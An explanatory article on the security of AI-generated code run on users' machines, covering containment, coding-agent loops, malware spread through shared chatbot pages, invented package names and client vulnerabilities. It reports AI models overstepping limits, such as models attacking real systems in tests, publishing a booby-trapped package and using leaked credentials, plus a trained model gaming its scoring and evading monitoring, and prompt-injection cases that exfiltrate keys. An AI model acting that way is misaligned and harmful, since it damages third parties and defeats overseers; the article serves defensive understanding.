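# AI-generated code run on users' own machines, beyond the AI developer's control

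## Where the AI provider's control ends

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text, and much of that text is code, from single commands to whole programs. Code has no effect until a computer runs it. Sometimes that computer belongs to the company behind the model, but very often it is the user's laptop or a server run by the user's employer. The company has then supplied instructions to a machine that it does not operate and cannot switch off.

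The *provider* is the company that trains or serves the model. It is more commonly called the "developer", but many of the users discussed here are software developers themselves. The *host* is the computer that runs the generated code, including its files, stored passwords and keys, and network connection. The *client* is the program on the host that exchanges data with the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are clients. *Hosted execution* means running generated code on the provider's own servers, and *local execution* means running it on a machine that the user or an employer controls.

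*Containment* means limiting what a system can reach, while supervision means overseeing what it does. The distinction comes from *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A permission prompt, which asks a user to approve one action, is supervision. A sandbox is containment because the operating system limits which files and network connections a process can use. Training a model to behave well counts as supervision here, since it changes what the model tends to do but not what it is able to do. Supervision fails whenever the supervisor misses something, and containment fails when the boundary has a hole or the thing worth protecting was already inside it.

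### The confinement problem

Computer scientists worried about untrusted programs long before AI could write programs on request. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer program that calls an untrusted service program. The service needs the customer's data to do its job, and the problem is how to ensure that it doesn't pass the data to the service's owner.

Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner collects later, but others are odd. The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, so the service can encode a few bits of data in the amount charged. It can also vary its load on the machine, and another program can read the message by measuring the system's performance. Forbidding a confined program from calling any other program would stop all of these leaks. Lampson thought that rule "quite impractical"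 and replaced it with a weaker one, transitivity, which requires any program that a confined program calls to be either trusted by the customer or confined too.

Lampson also observed that confinement is imposed on a program while it runs and is not part of the program itself. A script that a model writes inside a sealed container therefore loses the container's restrictions when somebody saves it to a laptop. The user's terminal, the next link in the chain, fails both parts of the transitivity test because it executes whatever it receives, with all of the user's permissions.

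A program's output is hard to confine. Lampson sorted leaks into storage, covert channels (such as the load on the system) and legitimate channels (such as the bill). *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, describes legitimate channels as a program's declared outputs. An engineer can try to close or narrow a covert channel because nobody needs it, but the declared output is the reason for running the program. Lampson's remedy for the bill was to let the customer fix its contents beforehand from a published price list. Nothing similar works for a model's answer, because a user who could specify the script in advance would not need to ask for it.

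The analogy is limited because Lampson focused on services leaking their customers' secrets and set aside the other way a service can injure its customer, which is by not doing what it promised. He saw no general technical solution to that problem short of certifying the program, though he noted that the customer at least keeps the wrong output as evidence. With generated code, failure to do what was promised is often the main problem. The user is also less likely to have evidence, since a wrong command may destroy the files that would have shown what went wrong.

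### Five steps from model to machine

Five steps separate a model from any damage on a host, and the people who can see and stop the process change along the way.

1. The model generates the code. This happens on the provider's servers, so the provider can inspect the text, train the model to refuse, filter the answer or close the account. (Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the provider, are the exception.) The user has seen nothing yet.
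2. The output reaches the user's side, either as text in a chat window or as a tool call, a structured request that the client carries out. The provider can withhold it up to this moment and cannot recall it afterwards. An employer can block the service on its own network.
3. Someone or something decides to run it. In a chat, that is the person who copies the command. In a coding agent, where model and client loop through commands until the task is done, it is the user at a permission prompt or an automatic reviewer, a separate model call that approves or blocks the action.
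4. The host executes it. The operating system can refuse, a sandbox can confine the process, and endpoint monitoring (security software that records and blocks suspicious activity) can raise an alarm or kill it. All of these belong to whoever runs the machine. The provider learns only what the client sends back to the model, and after a copied command it learns nothing.
5. Effects follow. Files disappear, or data leaves, or a change reaches a shared server. Whoever owns the affected thing may notice, possibly much later, and may be a stranger to both user and provider. It is too late to stop anything, so what remains is repair: backups, replaced keys, an apology.

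Control passes from the provider to the user's side between the second step and the third. That division has become less clear in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several of its paid plans have used an automatic reviewer by default since August 14. For those users, the provider's model now reviews commands at the third step, even though the commands are meant for machines the provider does not run. The user can still switch to another mode, and an administrator can turn the reviewer off for a whole organisation. The reviewer does not check commands that someone pastes into a terminal.

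The client software deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, point out that an agent installed on a user's own computer runs with the full privileges of the person who launched it. So does every component inside it, including those that parse the model's reply, pick a tool and check permission. A fault in any of them can therefore expose the user's whole account. A model's refusal has no effect if the parser drops it, and neither does a permission check that runs after the action. These are ordinary software bugs, and there are many of them. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published security advisories about the source code of a single agent, OpenClaw.

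At step one, the provider also sees only the requests that reach its servers, not the machines that send them. Anthropic found that it could not tell from its servers whether a request came from its desktop product, Claude Cowork, or from another program using the same interface, so it had to put one of its checks on the user's computer.

### A request to free up disk space

Suppose a user types: "My disk is nearly full. Get rid of what I don't need."

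In a hosted chat, a code interpreter runs model-written code to answer a user's question, usually without showing the code to anyone first. On claude.ai, this code runs in an isolated container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. If the model writes a command to list large files, the command stays within the provider's systems, and the container runs it without anyone's approval because there is little to lose. The command returns a list of files from the container's disk, not the user's. If the model then deleted everything it could reach, the session would lose some scratch files and copies of the user's uploads. The provider could stop the process at any point and discard the container.

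The hosted run cannot reach the laptop's files, so it can neither damage them nor free any space. Anthropic acknowledges that hosting limits both the potential damage and what the model can do. About the best the interpreter can offer is a clean-up script for the user to run on the laptop, and that code then runs locally.

Now a coding agent on the laptop gets the same request. The model issues a command to list folder sizes, and the client runs it and returns the result. Three items stand out: 40 gigabytes of cached software packages, a 60-gigabyte virtual machine that nobody has opened for a year, and 30 gigabytes in a folder called "old_export". The cache will rebuild itself. The virtual machine might be the only copy of a customer's test system. "old_export" might be junk or ten years of photographs, and the list doesn't show which. The model then issues one command that deletes all three.

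A user who reads shell commands fluently may catch the problem at step three. Many users will not, and Anthropic does not expect office workers to judge even a one-line command that finds and removes temporary files. An automatic reviewer might do better. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar incident from the company's own log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code project), and the agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched a pattern and issued a delete command. The reviewer's rules would block that command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the local copies. But the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands without the commands' results, to keep hostile text away from it. In the disk example, it would receive the request and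 the deletion command but not the folder list.

If the command passes, the laptop deletes the folders with the user's own permissions, and command-line deletion normally skips the recycle bin. A sandbox could have prevented this. The one in Claude Code allows changes only inside the project folder. But cleaning a disk requires deleting files outside that folder, so the user has to allow such changes first. The disk now has 130 gigabytes free, and the user won't know the photographs are gone until somebody asks for one.

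When the command ran on the user's laptop instead of the server, it was no longer confined to a disposable file system or kept apart from the user's files and saved passwords, and the provider could no longer stop it. The provider can still rely on the model's training and its own filters, and on the reviewer's verdict if the user is running the provider's client with the reviewer turned on. If the user had copied the command out of a chat and run it, the reviewer would not have checked it either.

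### Four causes of harm

The same deletion can have quite different causes, and the cause determines which safeguards could prevent it. Anthropic has published two lists of causes, one in its account of containment and one in its account of auto mode, which together give four causes.

- Careless or malicious users. Someone tells the agent to skip a check that annoys them, approves a destructive command they do not understand, or sets out to do damage.
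- Model mistakes and overeager actions. A mistake is a misjudgment of reach, such as taking a shared folder for a private one. An overeager action is a harmful step that the agent takes to complete the user's task but that the user did not authorize, such as using a password it came across.
- Outside attackers. They may attack the client like any other software, or use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the model reads. A text file in the downloads folder could carry an order to upload the user's documents during the clean-up.
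- A model pursuing goals of its own. It might, for instance, use the clean-up as cover for deleting the logs of its earlier actions.

Containment works the same way against all four, because a key that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, no matter who wants it. Supervision works better against some than others. A reviewer that compares each action with the user's request can catch an agent overstepping that request, but it can catch very little when the user gave the harmful instruction.

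The fourth cause is the contested one. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote of it, "We don't currently see this in practice". Events that summer raised doubts about that statement. On July 30 the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook real targets for simulated ones.

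Anthropic has since withdrawn that reading. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, named two faults in the models themselves: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On September 9, Anthropic gave a fuller assessment of four incidents. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public library where Python programmers get most of their add-on software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. When researchers reran it from points in the record with clearer signs that the systems were real, its behavior barely changed, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Anthropic still found no evidence of goals beyond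 the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight. By that account, these were extreme cases of overeager action, which belong under the second cause.

A separate case supports the same conclusion, as far as the published facts show. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Incident Report* that agents had acted against real people and organisations during a routine test. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and this time the testers had deliberately enabled internet access.

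The tests asked for an attack and ran without the public models' cyber safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. But the finding about goals is the company's judgment of its own product, though the independent evaluator METR has agreed to investigate. The finding also relies partly on the models' written reasoning, which in the Mythos 5 case misled one of the company's automated monitors. In its *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses a later system card to identify another weakness of tests. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated judge linked the model's internal signs of recognising a test to a concrete choice it made. The company gave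 little indication of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behavior.

The line between the second cause and the fourth may also be less firm than the list suggests. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that could be won by cheating. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems, tampered with its own scoring and tried to get around safety monitoring to get high scores. The company's public models did nothing as severe in the same cybersecurity simulations. It is unclear whether a high score counts as the user's task or as the model's own goal. For a laptop owner, the distinction matters mainly at step three. A person or a reviewer can catch the command when an agent oversteps openly, but a model that gains from going unnoticed has a reason to make the command look harmless.

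## Copying commands and code out of a chat

The simplest way for AI-generated code to reach a user's machine is copy and paste. Someone asks a chatbot how to empty a cache or repair a printer driver and copies the command from the answer into a terminal, the window for typing commands. The terminal runs it as it would a command copied from a textbook. Because no client is involved, nothing on the machine links the command to the conversation it came from.

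The provider has a record of the conversation, but it learns whether a command ran, on which machine and with what effect only if the user comes back and says so. Users are more likely to report a command that fails with an error message than one that deletes the wrong folder without warning. Whole scripts are even harder to track, because a user can save one to a file and it may run months later on a company server, started by a colleague who never saw the chat.

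A coding agent can list a folder before it deletes anything, but a chat model has only what the user typed, so its commands are written for a typical machine and may not suit the user's. The user could check the machine but often can't understand the command. Some install commands download a script and run it immediately, and even an experienced user can't tell from the command alone what the script will do. The command gives only the script's web address, and whoever controls that address can change the script at any time.

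### Shared chats that install malware

On December 5, 2025, the security firm Huntress investigated an alert about a password-stealing program on a customer's Mac. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* reports that the victim had searched Google for "Clear disk space on macOS". Links to two chatbot conversations, one with ChatGPT and one with xAI's Grok, appeared near the top of the results. The victim opened the ChatGPT link, read a tidy list of steps that supposedly wouldn't touch personal data, and pasted a command from it into the Mac's Terminal program. Huntress' analysts had expected to find a phishing email or a malicious installer, but found neither.

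The command fetched a script that asked for the system password, checked it silently and used it to take full control of the machine. The script then installed Atomic macOS Stealer, or AMOS, which collects saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to the attacker. If the Mac had either of two popular wallet programs, the malware replaced it with a fake that asked for the owner's recovery phrase. A background loop restarted the stealer within a second whenever it stopped.

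The ChatGPT page was real. An attacker had held the conversation, published it with ChatGPT's sharing feature and pushed the link up the search rankings. The victim never talked to the model, so any training to refuse or warn could only have worked while the attacker was producing the guide.

Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025) describes a similar campaign. The attackers worded their prompts until ChatGPT produced the guide they wanted, then cleaned up the earlier part of the conversation before sharing it. The guide supposedly installed Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, but delivered the same malware. The attackers promoted it with paid Google ads, whereas Huntress attributes the placement in its case to manipulated search rankings.

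Users have heard for years that they should check a page's address before trusting it, but that check failed in these cases. The address really was chatgpt.com. A domain shows who hosts a page, and here OpenAI was hosting something that an anonymous stranger had written. The ad that Kaspersky examined showed the domain without the rest of the link, which would have marked the page as a shared chat. ChatGPT did print "This is a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT & anonymous" above the text, but a reader has to know what that means.

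Kaspersky notes that attackers have abused Dropbox, Google Docs and GitHub in the same way. A chatbot page gives attackers one advantage over those services because visitors expect to find commands on it. A terminal command that would look odd in a stranger's shared document looks like ordinary help in a ChatGPT answer.

macOS raised no objection either. Gatekeeper, the part of the system that vets newly downloaded applications, does not inspect commands in the terminal. Browsers attach a quarantine mark to the files they download, but the usual command-line download tool does not, so the malware arrived without one.

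In 2026 the trick spread to Claude. Rankiteo's *Anthropic, Google, Medium and Apple* describes a campaign that used Claude's public artifacts, which are pages that a user creates with the model and then publishes. It credits Moonlock Lab with uncovering the campaign. In May, Berk Albayrak, a security engineer at Trendyol Group, reported Google ads that led to shared Claude chats posing as Apple Support, according to Moonlock's *Hackers are using shared Claude chats to drop malware* (2026). Malwarebytes' *Fake Claude search results lure Mac users into ClickFix attack* (2026) found that the ads appeared on searches such as "Claude Mac download".

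Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* tracked one operation through 106 malicious hostnames in seven weeks, about two new ones a day, before the operation moved to shared chats on claude.ai. The move probably saved the attackers trouble, because an employer can block an unfamiliar hostname but can't easily block claude.ai if its staff use Claude for work.

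The number of victims is uncertain. Trend Micro counts over 2,000 people whom the ads steered towards malicious pages, and Rankiteo reports over 15,000 people exposed to the artifact campaign, but neither is a count of infected Macs.

Anthropic banned the accounts involved and added measures against abuse, according to OffSeq's summary under the same title. Reports of the trick continued. In July, *Hackers hid dangerous malware on a page hidden in Anthopic's Claude.ai domain* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described another malicious artifact. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn this fake Claude install guide can be used to empty crypto wallets* (2026) covered Huntress's analysis of a stealer that spread through a shared Claude page and a paid ad.

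By autumn some campaigns were using counterfeit sites instead. *Fake Claude Code Installers Spread Through Google Ads* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported fake pages for Claude Code in October. In November the security company Cato Networks found ads for Claude Code, Codex and Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, running under the names of unrelated businesses. They included a nutrition company, which suggests that the attackers had hijacked advertisers' accounts, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake Claude Code and Homebrew Ads Hand Mac Developers a Malware Command* (2026). Sharing malicious chats may have become harder, but the order of events is weak evidence of this because the attackers Trend Micro described had used fake pages before they used shared chats.

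### How common paste attacks are

These campaigns are a type of paste attack, in which attackers use a web page to persuade people to paste a harmful command into their own computer. The security industry calls this ClickFix, and most descriptions involve a fake "prove you're human" test or a fake error message. Huntress uses the name only for that kind of lure and says its ChatGPT case was not ClickFix, while Kaspersky calls its own case a variation of ClickFix.

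The most quoted figure comes from the *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft's annual survey of threats (Microsoft, 2025), which attributes 47% of a certain set of intrusions to ClickFix. Two articles from The Hacker News describe that set differently. *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026) describes it as initial-access cases (how an attacker first got in) handled by Defender Experts, a Microsoft team that hunts for intrusions on customers' systems. *Threat Actors Don’t Want Better Attacks. They Want Repeatable Ones* (2026) describes it as the attacks in Microsoft's notifications. Either way, the 47% covers only attacks that one company's service noticed, not all cyberattacks.

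Another table in the same Microsoft report covers access brokers, criminals who break into organisations and sell that access to others. Attacks on login credentials account for 80% of their methods and malware for 1.25%. This is very different from the report's earlier finding, but the two may conflict less than they seem to, because paste attacks often install programs built to steal credentials.

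The main takeaways of the 2026 edition, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, still list ClickFix-style tricks among the heavily exploited ways attackers get in, but give no percentage for them (Microsoft, 2026). *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security firm ReliaQuest found ClickFix to be the leading way of delivering malware. Netskope Threat Labs' *ClickFix* also ranks it first worldwide, although its volume had fallen 31% from the previous period. All of these figures cover paste attacks in general, so they give little indication of how many people encounter one on a chatbot's page.

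### Package names that models invent

A copied command can be dangerous even when nobody has tampered with the chat. Programmers build on packages, ready-made libraries that they install with a single command from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Code from a model often installs or imports a package by name, and sometimes the model has made up a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist.

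Trying to install a package that a model invented usually produces an error message. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can ask a model common programming questions, note the package names it invents and publish malware under one of them. The next person who follows the same suggestion installs the attacker's code without seeing an error. This is called slopsquatting. Attackers also compromise existing packages, but that doesn't require a model to make a mistake.

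Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on two sets of Python and JavaScript questions. One set came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the other. The team checked the package names in 576,000 code samples against lists of registered packages. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open-source models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The models invented 205,474 different names, 81% of which were each invented by only one model.

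Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Churilov checked the names more strictly than the original study did, looking up each one in the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counting it as missing only if every lookup failed. A name registered after the model had produced it still counted as invented.

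| Model | Invented share of packages named | Share of answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini comes last on one measure and first on the other because it declined to answer or returned no usable code for almost a third of the questions. The main result is that the best of these models does no better than GPT-4 Turbo did in 2024. The gap between open and closed models has disappeared at this level, since DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, scores among the commercial ones.

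The error rates in the table may be too low, because the questions have been public since January 2025 and the models may have seen them in training. They may also be too high, because providers have since released newer models and Churilov did not test agents that can look up a package before recommending it, which could remove the problem. The rates also depend on the method. Earlier versions of the paper gave rates about a quarter higher, largely because they counted correct import lines as errors when a package's import name differed from its registered name.

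Attackers don't seem to be registering the invented package names quickly. Of 2,282 such names, 25 were registered within about six months. One of those packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who reserved the names to protect them.

Churilov's list of names that all five models invent was accidentally public from April to November. Someone registered about 1% of the published names, the same share as for the unpublished ones. However, the comparison was too small to detect any increase that left the share below roughly 10%.

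If 2 to 3.4% of answers contain an invented name, and someone registers about 1% of such names within six months, then roughly two to four answers in ten thousand point to a package that a stranger has since created. Most of those packages may be harmless. But the estimate assumes that the models suggest every invented name equally often, and a competent attacker would choose the frequent ones. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach the users of four providers. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

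Smaller models, which are the easiest for people to run on their own laptops without a provider, invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in four programming languages. The smallest DeepSeek model invented 39% of the packages it named, and 49% in Rust. The rates for larger versions of the same models were 16 to 21 percentage points lower.

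Checking that a package exists before installing it isn't enough protection. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that about half of the names that small local models invented were already on PyPI, as low-quality squats or lookalikes of real packages. This is consistent with Churilov's 1%, which excludes any name that existed when the model produced it, but it means the rough estimate above leaves out a second group of risky suggestions. *Names Can Hurt* adds a second layer of checks, retries, and a switch to another model when the retries fail. With all of these measures, the system produced clean code for 76% of 300 test prompts, some of which were designed to induce errors.

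### Warnings at the moment of pasting

Since macOS 26.4, released in March 2026, a Mac can block a copied command when the user pastes it into Terminal, the last point before it runs. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* describes two separate checks.

macOS shows an alert headed "Possible malware, Paste blocked" when someone who doesn't regularly use Terminal tries to paste in text copied from a source such as a website, a chat agent, or a messaging or email app. Apple advises using the alert's "Paste Anyway" button only if the command comes from a trusted source.

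The other check looks for known malware in the command or script itself. Apple mentions no "Paste Anyway" button for this check. Users can report an error if a command was blocked because a website in it was wrongly flagged as deceptive, so the check apparently covers web addresses as well as code.

*No Paste for You!* (Wardle, 2026) examines how Apple's paste protection works. Each paste creates a system event that contains the text and its source and destination programs, and Apple's malware scanner can block the paste before it completes. This is enough information to tell whether a command came from a browser or a programmer's editor. But Apple reserves the event for its own software, so other companies' security products cannot use it. Wardle's free security tool BlockBlock, which had added paste protection a month earlier, has to watch for the keyboard shortcut instead.

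A newcomer who pastes the command from the fake disk-cleaning guide, the attack the warning was built for, should now see an alert, and many people would stop there. Others may continue. The victim Huntress described believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and someone who trusts ChatGPT could honestly consider the source trusted.

This protection helps much less when the AI suggests a harmful command by mistake. Suppose the user with the full disk copies a clean-up command from a chat, and the command would also delete the photographs. If the user rarely uses Terminal, the alert may still appear, since it depends on the user's habits and where the text came from. But the alert warns about scammers, and the user knows where the command came from, so Apple's own advice points towards "Paste Anyway". The known-malware check finds nothing, because deleting a folder is a normal thing for a command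 to do. An install command for an invented package would probably pass the check too, since the harmful code is in the registry and not in the pasted line. At most, the alert gives the user a chance to reread the command.

People who use Terminal regularly don't get the warning. The exemption makes sense, because programmers paste commands all day and would soon learn to dismiss the alert without reading it. But the people who search for Claude Code or Homebrew are often programmers, and OffSeq describes the targets of the claude.ai campaign as technically skilled. The campaigns from May to November all came after Apple's update, so attackers clearly still found Macs worth targeting. This doesn't prove that the warning failed, since some victims may have had older versions of macOS.

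Other systems have partial equivalents. Windows Terminal warns by default when someone pastes several lines at once, but not when they paste a one-line command, and many paste attacks on Windows use the Run dialog instead. Chrome and Firefox block pasted code in their developer consoles until the user types a phrase to allow it. This protection was a response to an older scam that hijacked online accounts, and it doesn't affect commands pasted into a terminal.

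Asking a chatbot about a command may be a better check for honest mistakes. Kaspersky suggests pasting a suspicious command into a chatbot and asking what it does. When its researchers asked ChatGPT about the fake Atlas guide, ChatGPT's answer was that following it was not safe, even though the guide was on ChatGPT's own website. A user can also add information missing from the original request, such as that one of the folders holds photographs. This check only helps people who are already suspicious enough to ask.

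Providers could run that check themselves by having a model review any shared page that contains a terminal command before the page goes public. Removing a page after someone reports it protects later visitors but not those who have already pasted the command.

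## Coding agents and code interpreters that run what the model writes

A coding agent runs the commands it writes, so the user no longer has to copy them from a chat window into a terminal. A repair that would take a person a dozen rounds of copying can finish in under a minute, and nobody has to read the commands.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs the commands its model writes. The client first assembles a prompt from the user's message, standing instructions, the name of the current folder and a list of tools the model may call. The most powerful of these is the shell tool, which takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. The model's reply contains either a message for the user or a tool call, which includes the tool's name, the command and an identifier that the client uses to match the result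 to the call.

The client then parses the reply to extract the tool's name and arguments. Models sometimes get the format wrong. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a minimal agent for teaching and research with an 18-line main loop. If a reply doesn't fit the format, Ark prompts the model once for a corrected version and stops if that fails too. Ark also repairs small errors in the model's edits, such as wrong line counts, so the text it applies isn't always exactly what the model wrote.

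Next, the client checks the call against its rules, which may allow it, block it or refer it to the user or an automatic reviewer. If the call passes, the client asks the operating system to start a process. That process runs under the user's account because the client does, though a sandbox may narrow its access. The client then adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

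Codex resends the whole conversation with each request to the model, so the output of every command goes to whoever runs the model. That is usually OpenAI, but users can configure Codex to use any service with the same interface.

One of Valente's test tasks is to correct an off-by-one error in the page numbering of a small online shop's catalogue. Ark solved it with six tool calls in 18 seconds. An agent with a shell tool might fix the same bug with calls like these:

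| Call | What happens on the host | What the client returns to the model |
|---|---|---|
| List the files | A process lists the project folder | File names, including "products.py" and a folder of tests |
| Run the tests | A process loads the shop's code and runs it | One failure: page 2 starts with the wrong product |
| Read "products.py" | A process opens the file | The file's contents |
| Change one line | The client writes the new line to disk | Confirmation |
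| Run the tests again | A process runs the shop's code, including the new line | All tests pass |

The model then sends a closing message, and the user gets a working catalogue.

The last call in the table matters most here because it runs code that the model just wrote. Ark is unusually strict. It works on a temporary copy of the project, gives the model only five tools, always uses the same test command and asks the user before applying an edit. But the test command loads whatever code is in the project, including the model's additions. Ark checks the file paths used by its file tools, but not those used by the Python process that runs the tests. So an agent that can edit files and run tests can execute arbitrary code even if it has no shell tool.

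Some agents use a more rigid design. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends that the model write a complete plan before the agent reads anything from outside, so that text in a web page or file can't add a step later. This makes the agent more predictable but less able to adapt, which is a drawback when fixing bugs because the fix usually depends on what the agent finds in the files. A fixed plan also doesn't make the individual steps safe. Almost any plan for a coding task would include running the tests, and that step would run whatever code the model had written.

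### What the process can reach

On a programmer's laptop, a process running under the user's account can usually reach:

- **Source code and documents.** The process can open other projects on the disk as well as the one the agent is working on.
- **Cloud keys and passwords.** Command-line tools often keep these in ordinary files in the user's home folder, or in environment variables, which new processes inherit.
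- **Browser data.** This includes the browsing history and the cookies that keep the user logged in to websites. Browsers encrypt some of it, and the operating system may ask the user before releasing the key.
- **Internal networks.** If the laptop is connected to an employer's network, the process can contact databases and servers that are closed to the public internet.

The operating system allows or blocks a process's actions mainly based on the account the process runs under, regardless of whether a person typed the command or a model generated it.

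In an exercise Anthropic ran in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code, as a colleague might, and the employee ran it. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the file containing the employee's Amazon cloud keys and send the contents to an outside address. Claude followed these instructions in 24 of 25 attempts.

The model followed its user's instructions, and nothing suggests that it had a goal of its own. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. Training the model to follow its user more faithfully wouldn't have helped. The keys leaked because the process could read the file and connect to the internet, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on those two abilities would have prevented the leak.

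The model's intent still affects how often something goes wrong. Anthropic divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage that one failure could do. Better training has reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows with every extra permission. The privileges that the code inherits set the upper limit on that damage, whether the cause is an honest mistake or a deliberate attack.

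### Settings, hooks and local tool servers

A list of the model's tool calls doesn't include everything that runs during a session. Clients also start programs on their own.

Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* (2025) explains hooks, which are shell commands that Claude Code runs automatically in response to certain events. One hook might reformat every file the model edits, while another might block dangerous commands before they run. Hooks run with the user's permissions, and the model does not control whether they run. In December 2025, eight kinds of event could trigger a hook. Anthropic's current reference lists more than 30, and a hook can now also send a web request, call a tool or start another agent.

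Teams often keep their hooks in a settings file inside the project, so that everyone who copies the project gets the same ones. Anyone who can change the project can therefore choose commands that will run on colleagues' machines. Even programmers who review changes carefully may skim a settings file because it doesn't look like code.

Local tool servers are programs that run on the host and give the model more tools, such as one for querying a database. Most use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The client starts a server by running a command from a configuration file, which may be part of the project.

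A client's sandbox may not cover these programs. Codex's sandbox applies only to its built-in shell tool, and Bolin explains that tool servers have to enforce their own limits. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but according to Anthropic's documentation on isolation, the client's file tools, tool servers and hooks run directly on the host. To confine them too, the user has to run the whole client inside a boundary such as a container or a virtual machine.

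Even Claude Cowork, which runs the model's code in a virtual machine, keeps local tool servers outside it. Anthropic originally put them inside but found they were hard to audit there and tended to break when the virtual machine was updated. Some also needed to work with other programs on the host, such as databases. The company now treats them like any other software a user chooses to install. That is reasonable, but a user who hears that the agent runs in a virtual machine could easily assume that the tool servers do too.

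### Flaws that took effect before the trust prompt

When a user opens a new folder in Claude Code, the program asks whether they trust it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed. In the simplest case, a programmer copies a project to review a proposed change, and the project's settings file contains an attacker's hook, a command that runs automatically. Claude Code read the settings while starting up, so the hook ran before the question appeared.

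Anthropic's account describes the other two only as similar, but published reports give three likely candidates for flaws of this kind. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe two that they found at the security company Check Point:

- **Tool servers that approved themselves.** A project's settings could approve the project's own tool servers in advance. In the researchers' test, the server's start-up command opened a calculator on top of the unanswered trust prompt. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) lists this as a bug in how Claude Code implemented the prompt.
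- **A redirected connection.** A project's settings could change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests. The client contacted that address before the user had answered, and each request included the user's API key, the secret that identifies the account and pays for its use. An attacker with the key could also get at files that colleagues had stored in a shared workspace.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) explains that Claude Code checked the version of Yarn, a tool for installing packages, and that this check could run code named in the project's Yarn configuration.

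The hook case doesn't quite match these. Donenfeld and Vanunu reported a flaw involving hooks in July 2025, but in their test the hook ran after they had accepted the trust prompt. They complained that Claude Code ran the hook without asking again, even though the prompt had referred to running files "with your permission". Either there was another hook flaw or Anthropic's account simplifies this one.

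Anthropic says it fixed all three of its cases the same way, by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before it reads and acts on a project's settings. Donenfeld and Vanunu confirm that Claude Code no longer starts tool servers or sends requests before that point. For their hook flaw, Anthropic wrote a clearer warning. The three fixes took between 19 days and two months from the first report, and Anthropic released them all before Check Point published its findings.

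These changes give the decision back to the user, but someone who has just downloaded a project to work on it will usually click yes. The hooks then run with the user's full permissions.

### Hosted, embedded and local interpreters

With a code interpreter, the risk depends on where the code runs.

| Kind of interpreter | Where the code runs | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | A disposable container on the provider's servers | Uploaded files, and the provider's systems if the container fails |
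| Embedded | A company's own application, usually on its servers | The application's data and keys, and the company's internal services |
| Local | The user's machine | Whatever the user's account can open |

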